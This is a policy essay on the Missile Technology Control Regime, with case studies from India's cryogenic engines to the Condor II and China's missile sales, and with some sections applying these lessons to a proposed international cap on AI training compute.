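India wanted a launcher that could carry communications satellites to geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up. That requires an efficient upper stage, for which the best propellants are liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. Engines that burn these very cold liquids are called cryogenic. In 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the commercial arm of the Soviet space industry. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that the deal covered two cryogenic engines and the technology to make them.

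The United States objected that the deal was inconsistent with the MTCR guidelines, and the other members agreed. Neither India nor Russia, which had taken over the contract, was a member, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire* notes that Russia had promised to follow the guidelines. In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos that barred them from receiving licensed American exports, selling to the United States or winning US government contracts.

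India replied that it wanted the engines for commercial satellites. It also argued that no country had fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine, a good engineering point that The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) repeats. The claim is true of engines that burn liquid hydrogen. Some early long-range missiles, including the Soviet R-7 and the American Atlas, used liquid oxygen with kerosene, but both countries replaced them with missiles that were easier to keep ready.

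Under the MTCR's rules, the argument made little difference. The engine in the contract produced 76,000 newtons of thrust. If it burned for ten minutes, its total impulse would be:

76,000 × 600 ≈ 46 million newton-seconds

The engine's total impulse, or thrust over the whole burn, is more than forty times the regime's Category I limit of 1.1 million newton-seconds. The limit does not account for how awkward the propellant would be to use in a war. This capability-based rule therefore seems to have exaggerated the engine's danger, although some of the manufacturing skills might have helped with other rockets.

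The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reports that the United States offered Russia a share of the commercial satellite launch market and a part in the planned space station in return for giving up the technology transfer. After a week of talks in Washington in July 1993, Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian Space Agency, announced that Russia would supply finished engines but no more technology or production facilities. The two governments signed a memorandum on missile exports on 2 September.

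Koptev defended the decision to the Russian parliament on commercial grounds. India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reports his estimate that American cooperation would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India. He added that cancelling the contract would remove a potential competitor from the launch market. His remarks are evidence only of Russia's motives, but they gave Indians good reason to suspect that nonproliferation policy served commercial interests.

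India Environment Portal's *Indian officials optimistic* reports that in July Russia offered India either engines without the technology or launches at reduced prices, and that India found both unacceptable. India eventually agreed to take seven flight engines and two mock-ups for ground tests. It also sped up work on its own cryogenic engine. Some of the knowledge may have leaked by then, since The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* quotes an Indian space scientist who said that ISRO had received drawings of the engine.

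The settlement allowed India to use the engines without learning how to make them. It also followed the guidelines fairly closely, since they allow rare exports of Category I hardware but never of the factories that produce it. Each engine could fly only once, so Russia could provide engines for a launch without giving India a lasting supply. The arrangement was less successful at persuading India to keep depending on Russia.

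### North Korean and Iranian launches

The claim that launchers and missiles are interchangeable has also shaped international law. After North Korea launched a rocket in April 2009 and tested a nuclear device the next month, the UN Security Council demanded in Resolution 1874 that it not conduct "any launch using ballistic missile technology". North Korea maintained that it was launching satellites, but the wording covered satellite launches too, because a satellite launcher uses ballistic missile technology whatever it carries.

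Security Council Resolution 1929 of 2010 prohibited Iran from activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches that used ballistic missile technology. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear agreement of 2015, only called on Iran to refrain, and it applied to missiles "designed to be capable" of carrying nuclear weapons. The added words "designed to be" made the test depend on intention rather than performance, so Iran could argue that it had not designed its missiles or launchers for that purpose. The provision expired in October 2023. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the same resolution to restore the earlier bans, although Iran, Russia and China deny that the restoration is valid.

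These resolutions apply only to the states they name. In May 2026, the UN's disarmament office reminded governments that no treaty limits the spread, acquisition or use of missiles in general (UNODA, 2026). Western diplomats who object to a launcher programme in any other state must therefore rely mostly on argument, and Van Diepen considers the interchangeability of launcher and missile technology the foundation of their case.

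### American policy from 1993 to 2026

In August 1993 the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the Clinton administration was considering a plan to let countries with legitimate space programmes buy American rocket technology if they accepted safeguards and monitoring. The policy announced in September was stricter. The White House's *Non Proliferation & Export Control Policy* (1993) kept a strong presumption of denial for exports of complete launchers and their major components to any country. The administration would not support launcher programmes outside the MTCR or encourage new ones even among members.

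In practice, "new" meant any programme the United States had not supported before 1987. Van Diepen writes that American exports therefore generally went only to the European Space Agency and Japan. India obtained an exception in 2005, according to Breaking Defense's *New Biden MTCR policy will free long-range missile tech, space launcher sales*. A former official told the same outlet that Australia and Britain had become a particular problem. The United States was working with them on nuclear-powered submarines while refusing to sell them liquid-fuelled launcher stages.

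President Biden replaced the 1993 policy with a memorandum signed on 3 January 2025. The White House published only a summary, saying that officials would consider launcher exports case by case for "select and vetted partner space programs", including commercial ones. They could also support some partners' military missiles and drones. The United States would still generally refuse to support Category I military missile programmes outside the MTCR.

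The summary excludes transfers of "complete production facilities" that have everything needed to make a Category I system independently. Van Diepen reads this as reaffirming the regime's absolute ban on exporting production facilities. But the word "complete" might allow the export of part of a factory, and outsiders cannot check without the full text.

Van Diepen objects that the memorandum separates space launchers from military missiles, which American diplomats had always insisted were the same. The United States may now assist a launcher programme in a country outside the regime while refusing to assist that country's military missiles. If the United States accepts this distinction for its partners, Iran or North Korea can claim it too, and other governments have less reason to help Washington oppose their launches. He also expects the exports to hurt American companies in the long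 run by helping foreign competitors.

Wilson and Swope think the old policy did more harm, because it denied technology to allies that had no weapons of mass destruction while neither friends nor rivals adopted the same strict interpretation. South Korea turned to Russian suppliers, and its first satellite launcher, the Naro-1, flew with a Russian first stage. In that case, American restraint changed who sold the stage and who gained influence from the sale, but it did not keep South Korea from getting one.

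The South Korean example shows that refusal had drawbacks, but it does not answer Van Diepen's argument about precedent. A better answer is that the Security Council imposed its bans on North Korea and Iran because of their nuclear programmes, so Washington can oppose their launchers without claiming that every launcher is a missile. That answer is much weaker against a country with no record of violations, where the argument that launchers and missiles use interchangeable technology was most useful. Henry Sokolski, who ran nonproliferation policy at the Pentagon under George H. W. Bush, told Breaking Defense that sharing dangerous missile technology with friends was a policy decision, but that presenting it as nonproliferation was wrong.

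Wilson and Swope would go further and have the regime distinguish commercial launchers for trusted allies from ballistic missiles, and liquid-fuelled launchers from solid-fuelled ones. Officials can at least check which propellant a launcher uses. But liquid fuel alone is a poor sign of peaceful intent, since Scuds and many larger missiles burn storable liquids. Distinguishing storable propellants from liquid hydrogen would better reflect military usefulness, and it would have favoured India in 1993.

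A rule based on trusted buyers also requires governments to watch a growing number of companies, because a vetted space agency may buy from or supply an unvetted one. SIPRI researchers examined private space firms in 84 countries, 49 of them outside the MTCR. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that more than half of the 49 had companies working on missile technology, while just over a third of those states had adopted a recent version of the regime's control list.

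The second Trump administration has continued in the same direction. In August 2026, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) said that further reforms to how the United States applies the MTCR "may be appropriate" for close allies. The White House's *National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), signed on 20 August, ordered the State and Commerce departments to update their export controls within 120 days, by 18 December. Until they do, companies must follow the older detailed regulations. In CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* (2026), Wilson complains that the high-level policy changes have hardly affected those regulations.

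### Supervised launches and advance notice

Governments can also let a country use a launcher without giving it the technology. A technology safeguards agreement allows American rockets or satellites to use a launch site abroad. The American company keeps custody of its equipment, and only people approved by the United States may enter the areas where crews assemble and prepare it. The host earns money and gains a working spaceport, but its engineers cannot examine the rocket.

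These agreements can take a long time. Canada and the United States announced in August 2024 that they had finished the substantive negotiations on one, which a company in Nova Scotia needs to bring American rockets to its spaceport. Two years later SpaceQ, a Canadian space news site, found no public record that anyone had signed it. Wilson and Swope suggest that the closest allies might rely on ordinary export licences instead.

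The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's objection to safeguards applies less to technology safeguards agreements. The center was criticising plans under which a country would own a launcher and outsiders would watch for misuse. Under a technology safeguards agreement, the host never owns the launcher, so it has nothing to convert into a missile unless it seizes the rocket. However, the host stays dependent on the supplier. Mahnken and Nolan proposed extending this idea through an international agency that would provide launches to countries that promised not to build launchers. India's rejection of cheap Russian launches suggests that such an agency would have trouble recruiting the most ambitious countries.

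The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement from 2002, deals with identical technology by treating space launchers and missiles alike. Its members notify one another before launching either kind of rocket and make annual declarations about their programmes, so nobody has to decide whether a rocket is a weapon. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) points out that the code has 145 subscribing states but sets no deadline for notifications and has no firm definition of the rockets it covers.

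China has not subscribed. In July 2026 it tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed they had received notice, but the State Department complained that it came only a few hours before the launch and contained too little detail. On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments responded at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), reproduced by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, calls for at least 24 hours' notice of launches of satellites and of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. The notice should give the class of rocket, the launch area, the planned direction and the launch window.

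China's ambassador rejected the statement as "political" and said that China gave notice voluntarily and was not bound by the code. The 41 governments were asking for little, since they stressed that notifications "do not constrain any nation's military development". Notice makes it less likely that someone will mistake a satellite launch for an attack, but a country can still learn to build missiles by launching satellites.

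### Exemptions for civilian AI training

Governments negotiating a cap on AI training would be asked to exempt peaceful work, as the MTCR's founders were. The missile record suggests they could exempt work by its purpose, exempt trusted operators, or allow supervised access. Applying these options to AI is an inference, and AI is the harder case. A space launcher has a different payload and flight path from a missile, but an inspector at a data centre would see the same chips and similar electricity use whether a company was training a model for hospitals or for an air force. Often the company would not know how its model would be used, because customers find uses for a general model after training.

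If a treaty capped training at 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted medical research, a company might use the exemption to train a model that also learned chemistry, programming and several languages, which are all useful in medicine. An army could then use the model as it was or adapt it with further training. If the adaptation took 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 of the chips assumed earlier could finish it in about 29 days, and this would be much easier to hide than the original run. An exemption by purpose would fail because it would depend on a promise about the model's future use. Similarly, the SLV-3's peaceful purpose did not prevent India from using its technology in the Agni missile.

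An exemption based on what a model can learn would be stronger than one based on the developer's stated purpose, because inspectors could check the training data and the model's design. A model trained only on weather records cannot write computer viruses, just as a liquid hydrogen engine makes a poor weapon whoever owns it. The exemption would have to exclude dangerous specialities, such as some biological models, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody added other data during the run. It would not satisfy the companies that want to train general models, which are the ones a cap is mainly meant to restrain.

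Choosing trusted operators works better for exports than it would for a cap on training. The United States can decide alone which allies may buy its launchers, and it used a similar approach in its 2025 rule on model weights, which favoured companies from 18 partners. Under a cap shared with China, each government would nominate its own companies and see the other's exempt training runs as the threat the cap was supposed to prevent. Trust in an operator also does not protect against theft or help if a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, and such behaviour is a main reason some people want a cap.

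Supervised access has the best precedent, in technology safeguards agreements and Russia's sale of finished engines to India. Governments could allow one project to train above the cap at a jointly controlled site. Hospitals, companies and ministries around the world could then use the model over the internet without receiving its parameters. The supervisors could record how people used it, refuse dangerous requests and cut off users who broke the rules. They would also need the power to stop the training run, since the model could become dangerous before anyone outside could use it.

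Copying is the greatest weakness of this plan because a stolen model, unlike a rocket engine, can be used repeatedly. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer in about 13 minutes. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center thought even a few hours was too little warning of a launcher's misuse. Supervisors of an AI model would therefore have to make copying physically difficult, for example by restricting every connection that leaves the site, because an alarm would come too late.

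States would also have to accept the dependence that India refused. A shared model would be more attractive than cheap launches if members had a real part in running it and no single government could cut them off. But a state that expected AI to decide its military position would probably still want its own model.

Without an exemption, governments would have to rely on a cap high enough that most civilian work falls below it, just as satellites and small scientific rockets fall outside the missile limits. This would become harder over time. If governments lowered a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP tenfold a year to keep up with better training methods, it would be 10²⁴ after two years. Unless its own methods had improved enough to bring it under the new cap, a climate model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would be legal at first and illegal two years later, despite being no more dangerous. The narrow exemption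 for models with harmless data would then matter much more than at the start.

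## Whether the regime slowed missile programmes

Most defenders of the MTCR claim only that it delayed missile programmes. Testing that claim means separating delay from the other effects of export controls, which can also raise a missile's cost, force its makers to accept a worse one, or persuade a government to give it up. Ozga drew up a similar list in 1994, adding the conversion of military projects to civilian use. In the regime's best-known success, Argentina's Condor II missile was delayed, became more expensive and was abandoned. The case shows how hard it is to separate the regime's effects from those of other pressures.

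### The Condor II

Argentina's air force began with the Condor I, a single-stage rocket meant to carry 400 kg over 150 km. According to NTI, defeat by Britain in the Falklands War of 1982 led the air force to seek a missile that could carry 500 kg over 1,000 km and hit the islands from the mainland. A French embargo had left Argentina with only five Exocet missiles for the war, and its pilots were ill-prepared to fight more than 400 miles out to sea.

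Argentina lacked the industry to build such a missile alone, so it partnered with Egypt and Iraq, which wanted to be able to strike Israel. Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost of the project, which was worth more than $3 billion. Egypt was to obtain foreign technology, and Argentina was to develop and test the missile. An American official told the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks weapons programmes, that the plan was then to "pass the cookbook to Egypt and Iraq". Bowen reports that by July 1988 American intelligence believed Egypt and Iraq would each receive 200 missiles.

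About 20 West European firms and more than 150 engineers worked on the project. A Swiss group, Consen, managed the technical side. The West German firm MBB and France's Sagem worked on guidance, Italy's SNIA-BPD on the motors, and West Germany's MAN on mobile launchers. Estimates of the payload the missile could carry about 1,000 km range from 350 kg to 500 kg, but even at the lowest estimate, it could carry 500 kg well beyond 300 km.

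The regime did little to stop this trade at first. Bowen writes that in the winter of 1987–88, months after the founders announced the MTCR, it emerged that firms in several member countries were still supplying the project. Sweden and Switzerland, where other suppliers were based, had not yet joined. Enforcement then improved. Members made the Condor II a priority at their first policy meeting, in September 1988. That year American prosecutors charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist in California, with conspiring to export missile materials. He later admitted illegally exporting 436 pounds of carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed the defence minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989.

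Iraq was already losing patience with the slow progress and suspected its partners of siphoning off money. *Badr-2000*, a Federation of American Scientists account that uses the Iraqi name for the missile, attributes the slow progress partly to the need to buy technology covertly. In 1987 Iraq signed a contract for 17 complete missiles, but it received none and ended its contracts in late 1988. It then got some more equipment directly from the companies, but UN inspectors concluded that it never completed a missile.

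Argentina could not afford to continue alone. A dummy flight test in 1988 had exposed serious technical problems. NTI cites an estimate by the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry that finishing the missile without partners would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion, three times its overdue foreign debt payments at the time. Inflation had reached 40 per cent a month. When the new president, Carlos Menem, visited Washington in September 1989, American officials warned that Argentina would lose US credits and funding if the project continued. Menem overruled the air force, and a year later told President George H. W. Bush that the project had stopped. Argentina sent components abroad for destruction and decided in 1993 to tear down the factory. In February 1993 the United States had agreed to sell it advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems.

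Bowen gives most of the credit to the technology embargo and American diplomacy. In *Looking Back* (2007), a review of the regime's first twenty years, the security specialist Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu calls the embargo a contributing factor and gives at least equal weight to domestic politics and better regional relations. The return of civilian rule in 1983 cannot explain the cancellation by itself, because the civilian government approved the Condor II by secret decree in April 1985.

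The shortage of money and the denial of technology were connected. Iraq stopped paying partly because no missiles arrived, and covert buying was one reason none did. The missing parts are also some evidence that export controls had an effect. By 1990 Argentina had a factory and five prototypes but still had major problems with guidance. UN inspectors believed that Iraq had acquired technology for the first-stage motor but none for guidance or launchers. Much of the guidance work depended on firms in West Germany and France, both founding members of the regime. Denial probably delayed the missile and helped to drive away the partner that was paying for it. Debt and American pressure then led to its cancellation.

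Argentina's partners, Iraq and Egypt, kept pursuing missiles while the Condor II stalled. Iraq modified its Soviet Scuds to fly farther. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, it went from a feasibility study in late 1986 to producing three modified missiles a day by April 1988. Egypt learned from North Korea how to build Scuds. The main effect on both countries was that they ended up with an older design.

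Iraq also kept some of what it had learned. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had started work on another long-range solid-fuel missile in 2000 or 2001. The group traced the idea to the Badr-2000. But UN inspectors had overseen the destruction of the earlier plant, and without it Iraq could not get beyond research and development.

### Brazil, South Africa and Central Europe

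Brazil cancelled two families of military missiles in the early 1990s, the SS series from the company Avibras and the MB series from Orbita. Its satellite launcher, the VLS, survived, but Bowen writes that the embargo brought it to "a virtual standstill" by cutting off technology, expertise and investment. One bottleneck was heat treatment, an ordinary industrial process that strengthens metal. Brazil had sent rocket casings to the United States for treatment. After a dispute between the State Department and the Pentagon, Washington returned seven treated casings but said it would allow no more. Brazil reportedly obtained guidance technology on the black market despite the embargo, but the launcher still fell behind.

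South Africa had been developing a medium-range rocket with Israeli help. In 1991 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on the state arms company, Armscor, and persuaded Israel to end the work. American officials also argued that a South African satellite launcher would never pay for itself. South Africa abandoned the launcher in June 1993, citing the poor economics and its wish to join the MTCR, which it did in 1995. The economic argument was probably sincere, since established rockets already dominated the market. But restrictions on foreign parts also make a launcher more expensive, so the two reasons overlap.

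Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia destroyed missiles they already had, many of them ageing Soviet Scuds. This was a success for the regime's membership rules rather than its export controls. The Arms Control Association says that Poland and the Czech Republic acted partly to improve their chances of joining. Slovakia never became a member, so membership cannot be the whole explanation. All five countries also wanted closer ties with the West, and they lost little by giving up old Scuds.

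### The programmes that continued

Five states developed much longer-range missiles in the same period:

| State | Around the regime's early years | Later capability |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Jericho II tests, 1987–89 | About 1,400 km by 2006 |
| India | First Agni test, 1989 | 3,500–5,000 km by 2018 |
| Pakistan | Hatf II test, 1989 | About 2,000 km by 2006 |
| Iran | Imported Scuds, 300–600 km | More than 1,200 km by 2018 |
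| North Korea | Nodong test, 1993, about 1,000 km | At least 8,000 km by 2018 |

The regime may still have slowed missile programmes. Bowen cites Karp's observation that Iran, Iraq and North Korea had mostly been unable to progress beyond the technology of two Soviet missiles, the Scud and the SA-2. Brazil, India and Israel had passed this "Scud barrier" because they began earlier and had years of access to Western technology. This is good evidence that the later programmes produced lower-quality missiles, since the states that started late were limited to designs that suppliers had already exported.

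The barrier did not last. In October 2010 North Korea displayed the Musudan, apparently derived from a Soviet submarine missile, and by 2018 it had a missile that could reach the western United States. The 1995 American intelligence estimate that Robert Gates's panel reviewed predicted that no new country would have a missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. The prediction held, which counts in the regime's favour because the estimate relied on export controls. But North Korea was desperately poor in the 1990s, and nobody knows how quickly a richer North Korea would have built such a missile under the same controls.

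Controls may also have encouraged some states to become self-sufficient. Sidhu quotes an official Indian justification for the missile programme that cited the need to reduce vulnerability to embargoes, and he argues that the regime revived waning domestic support for such programmes. He also points to the many missile tests after 1987, but this is weak evidence because engineers must have designed most of those missiles before the regime existed. Bowen believes that India would have progressed "much further" by 1997 without the embargo. Both may be right, if the embargo delayed India by several years but also led it to build an industry that later embargoes could hardly affect.

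### What the scholars counted

Spector lists nine successes and five serious setbacks for the regime. The numbers mean little by themselves, because India is on both lists, as a programme the regime impeded and as one that grew anyway. Spector also counts China's 1992 decision not to send M-11 missiles to Pakistan as a success, but Karp writes that China supplied them in 1992–93. Spector concedes that outside events, such as changes of leadership and the collapse of the Soviet Union, helped in virtually every case, but argues that the regime gave diplomats an agreed standard to press when such events created an opening.

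Karp counted four candidates for intercontinental missiles in 2012 (India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan), down from roughly a dozen countries that were considering them in the late 1980s. He credits much of the fall to the growing belief that states should not spread or seek such missiles. His reasons are that rocket technology was becoming easier to acquire and that several states that gave up missiles went on building space launchers. But a country that was considering a missile may never have built one, so the dozen is a poor measure of what would have happened without the regime.

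Mistry is less impressed because he looks at whether determined states eventually succeeded. In an article, he and Thomas Graham, a former American arms control negotiator, observe that by 2006 five regional powers had built and tested intermediate-range missiles and more than 25 countries had short-range ones. They accept that the regime could still delay more advanced missiles. This is compatible with Bowen's favourable verdict, since Bowen asked whether programmes had slowed by 1997, and a programme can slow down and still succeed.

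Statistical studies suggest that the regime had a modest effect. Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, analysed 119 countries from 1967 to 1997. The more of a country's neighbours had ballistic missiles, the more likely it was to acquire them too. The norm that grew out of the MTCR made acquisition less likely, but not by enough to offset the effect of neighbours' missiles. Knox (2017) compiled data on every state's ballistic missiles and also concluded that the regime had slowed their spread. The regime began just before the Cold War ended, so in both studies a fall in demand for missiles could look like an effect of export controls. Data on which states own missiles are also of little use for measuring how much the regime delayed missile programmes or reduced the quality of the missiles they produced.

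The most direct evidence comes from officials in the missile programmes of China, India, Russia and Ukraine. A paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, a panel set up by Congress, drew on discussions with them and reported that controls had delayed or blocked access to many technologies, or just raised their price. One official at a Chinese rocket academy complained that "our lab does not get the US technology we want."

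The evidence is strongest for delays and lower quality in missile programmes that depended on foreign parts. Programmes very likely cost more as well, but hardly anyone has measured how much of the increase came from export controls. States nearly always needed another reason to abandon a programme, such as a debt crisis, a new government or the prospect of better relations with Washington.

### Conditions for denial, and AI training

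Denial worked best against countries that needed difficult components from a few foreign firms, could not make them at home, and wanted something from the governments refusing to supply them. Argentina met all three conditions. India had a stronger industry, and North Korea was so isolated that other governments had little left to threaten it with. These conditions can change. Karp cites the Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin's view that by 2012 Iran's industry had advanced too far for export controls to stop it, and that imports only sped up its progress.

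None of these writers discussed AI, so applying their findings to it is an inference. The most advanced AI chips come from even fewer companies than the twenty that served the Condor II, and very few countries can make them. A developer that cannot buy them is therefore somewhat like Argentina, at least until its own country produces adequate substitutes. However, it is less likely to give up, because it can sell access to even a second-rate model, whereas the Condor II cost a bankrupt government money.

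Training methods are much harder to withhold, because they spread through papers and through researchers who change jobs. The missile regime has the same weakness. Sokolski (2002), in *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense*, wrote that governments had rarely, if ever, used the MTCR to stop transfers of know-how. His remedies included monitoring what foreign students learned and restricting where missile experts travelled. Similar rules for AI researchers would be very intrusive. Know-how also matters more in AI than in rocketry, because better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, whereas Iraq's knowledge was of limited use without a plant.

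A simple calculation gives the delay that a shortage of chips might cause. Suppose that a developer can get only a fraction of the leader's training compute but learns every new method at the same time. It matches the leader's present model once better methods have reduced the compute required to what it has:

delay in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ developer's compute) ÷ ln(yearly fall in compute needed)

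| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay with a third of the leader's compute | Delay with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 19 months | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 3 months | 7 months |

Epoch AI's central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a rival limited to a tenth of the leader's compute is one year behind. The gap stays at a year only while the restriction holds, and it disappears if the rival steals the leader's model or the leader publishes it.

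Six months can matter a great deal to a company or an army only a few months ahead, but it helps a government that hopes to negotiate less, because the MTCR's founders took almost four and a half years to get from President Reagan's directive to an agreement. Karp thought the time gained through export controls should be used to resolve the conflicts that made states want missiles, which can take even longer.

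A training cap would slow the leader as well. If training compute would otherwise grow about 4.5-fold a year while better methods cut the compute needed tenfold, the combined effect would equal a 45-fold increase in compute. Under a fixed cap, only the tenfold gain from better methods would remain, so a year's progress would take about 20 months. This delay of about eight months assumes that developers were already training at the cap and that better methods kept coming at the same rate. Eight months is enough to test a model thoroughly or to repair software that the next model might attack, if those responsible have plans and staff ready when the cap begins.

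## Suppliers that broke or stood outside the regime

Export controls delay a missile programme only while the suppliers it depends on refuse to sell. Some MTCR members have sold missiles that other members thought the rules forbade, and China and North Korea have sold missiles from outside the regime. These sales weakened the regime but did not destroy it, partly because each supplied one buyer with a limited number of weapons. A developer that publishes a powerful AI model supplies everyone at once, so one defector could damage a cap on AI training far more than one missile seller could damage the MTCR.

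### The Black Shaheen

In the 1990s the French company Matra offered the United Arab Emirates (UAE) a cruise missile based on its Apache, which aircraft launch from well outside a target's defences. Barrie reported for FlightGlobal that sources close to some member governments feared the sale would break the Category I rules, at least in spirit. France and Britain went ahead and sold the UAE the Black Shaheen, a version of the Storm Shadow missile.

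The sellers and the United States disagreed about the missile's range, according to a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. France and Britain calculated it at sea level, got less than 300 km, and concluded that the sale complied with the guidelines. The United States calculated it at altitude, got more than 400 km, and considered the sale a violation. Both figures could be right, because a jet engine uses less fuel per kilometre in thin air, so the same missile flies farther at altitude. Radar can detect it more easily there, so an air force attacking a defended target would care more about the sea-level figure. But the regime's limit applies to what a missile could do, which favours the American figure.

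The payload was close to the limit too. Published specifications usually give the Storm Shadow a warhead of about 450 kg, which on its own would put the missile in Category II. But the annex also counts arming devices and the fittings that hold a munition as payload. If the missile really could fly 400 km, an engineer could have replaced some of its fuel with a heavier warhead and still reached 300 km.

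In 2002 members standardised how they calculate the range of cruise missiles. The annex now assumes the most fuel-efficient flight, which is close to the method the Americans had used. The change settled how members would measure later missiles but did not reverse the sale.

France and Britain faced no penalty, because the regime has none. A member with a complaint can take it up with the other government or raise it at the annual plenary, but is unlikely to complain in public. Ozga observed in 1994 that members avoided criticising the regime openly, and that they kept quiet about American sanctions unless they were involved in the deal that prompted them.

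The no-undercut policy did not help the United States either. It requires members to consult a government that has already refused the same export, so a government that merely objects to another member's sale cannot use it.

### Russia as a member

Russia joined in 1995, and the United States has been suspicious of its exports for almost as long. According to a note in the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, a law Congress passed in 2000 required the president to certify each year, for up to five years, that official reports on transfers to Iran had not named any of the Russian companies working with American ones on missile-related technology. The president could also cancel licences for joint work on commercial rocket engines if the foreign partner traded in controlled missile items.

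According to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, North Korea was accused in 2014 of acquiring a copy of the Russian Kh-35 cruise missile. The missile did not violate the MTCR guidelines, but UN sanctions banned the export of cruise missiles to North Korea.

Since 2022 Russia has also become a customer, firing North Korean ballistic missiles and Iranian-designed drones at Ukraine. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports clear evidence that North Korea sent Russia banned arms in 2025. These purchases violate a UN embargo but not the MTCR guidelines, which cover only a member's exports.

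What Russia gives North Korea in return could break the regime's rules. Wilson and Swope quote a former secretary of state's warning that Moscow intended to share "advanced space and satellite technology" with North Korea. They add that the head of the US Indo-Pacific Command expected Russia to provide missile technology as well. Neither prediction proves that a transfer took place. Under the regime's rules, helping North Korea with a large satellite launcher would be as serious a breach as helping it with a missile.

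Russia held the MTCR's chair when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It had hosted the plenary in Sochi four months earlier, and it handed over to Switzerland that October. Members held plenaries in 2022 and 2023 but not in 2025, because they could not agree on a chair. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, adds in a July 2026 report that the regime also published no statements in 2025. The EEAS does not say who was responsible. Russia is the most likely candidate, since SIPRI reports that it vetoed additions to the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar regime for conventional arms and goods with civilian and military uses.

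Other members have also used their veto. Italy blocked India's application to the MTCR in October 2015, and India joined the following June after the two countries reached a deal. Members have also gone a year without a plenary before, in 2010.

Nine EU countries, including Estonia and Cyprus, are still waiting to join the MTCR, and the EEAS describes the blockage as longstanding. They have no seat at the meetings but must still follow the rules, because EU law applies the MTCR's guidelines and lists in all 27 member states. The EU also worked around deadlock over new technologies in September 2025, when it added to its common control list several items that the export control regimes had failed to adopt.

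The regimes still make small updates, according to SIPRI. The MTCR's April 2024 revision changed a single technical note about iron alloys. Wilson and Swope call Russia a "very notional" member and suggest that the other members either make decisions without it or form a new group. Those members have a further reason to do so, because members share intelligence and tell one another which exports they have refused. A member that was helping North Korea could use this information to learn which North Korean purchases the others were watching.

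### How the American sanctions law works

The United States has had its own penalties since November 1990. The law applies to any foreign person or company that knowingly trades in an item on the MTCR annex, tries to, or helps someone else to. The trade must contribute to missiles in a country that is not an "MTCR adherent", a term that in this law includes members. If the president determines that all this happened, the penalties are mandatory unless an exemption or waiver applies:

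| What the company supplied | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A Category II item | No US government contracts or export licences for missile equipment and technology for two years |
| A Category I item | No US government contracts of any kind, and no licences for any item on the US list of military goods, for at least two years |
| Either, if it substantially helped a missile programme | In addition, a ban on importing the company's products for at least two years |

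The president can waive the sanctions by deciding that a waiver is essential to national security and giving congressional committees 45 working days' notice. The sanctions also do not apply if an adherent's government authorised the export under its own laws and nobody deceived it. This exemption covered the Black Shaheen sale, provided that France and Britain had properly licensed it.

In 1999 Congress narrowed the exemption so that it no longer protects companies that answer to a government that makes certain transfers itself. Congress defined those transfers by referring to a law on aid to the former Soviet states, so it evidently had Russia in mind. For other countries, the exemption makes membership valuable, because a government that joins can approve exports for which its companies might otherwise face sanctions.

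One weakness of the law is that penalties follow only after a presidential determination, so an administration that wants to avoid them has a reason not to make one. This mattered a great deal with China.

### China's sales and promises

In 1988, before it had made any commitment to limit missile exports, China made its largest known missile sale: several dozen DF-3 missiles, with a range of about 3,000 km, to Saudi Arabia. According to NTI, the only other country to have transferred missiles with a range above 600 km is the United States, which sold Polaris and Trident missiles to Britain. The sale to Saudi Arabia caused an international uproar and helped to strengthen controls such as the MTCR.

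China broke a promise when it sent M-11 missiles to Pakistan, at least as Washington understood that promise. The following table is taken from the sanctions and promises that Kan (2015) lists in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a report for the US Congress.

| Period | American action | Chinese promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Sanctions on two companies | To follow the MTCR | The United States waived the sanctions in March 1992, and China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan that November |
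| 1993–94 | Sanctions on the aerospace ministry and its companies | A joint statement reaffirming the first promise | A waiver in November 1994, then more Chinese help for missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran |
| 2000 | A finding that Pakistan had received complete M-11s | Not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles | A waiver, then 12 reported shipments of missile parts to Pakistan in early 2001 |
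| 2001–02 | Sanctions on a metallurgical equipment company | Published export controls | No waiver, and new sanctions from 2003, several of them over transfers to Iran |

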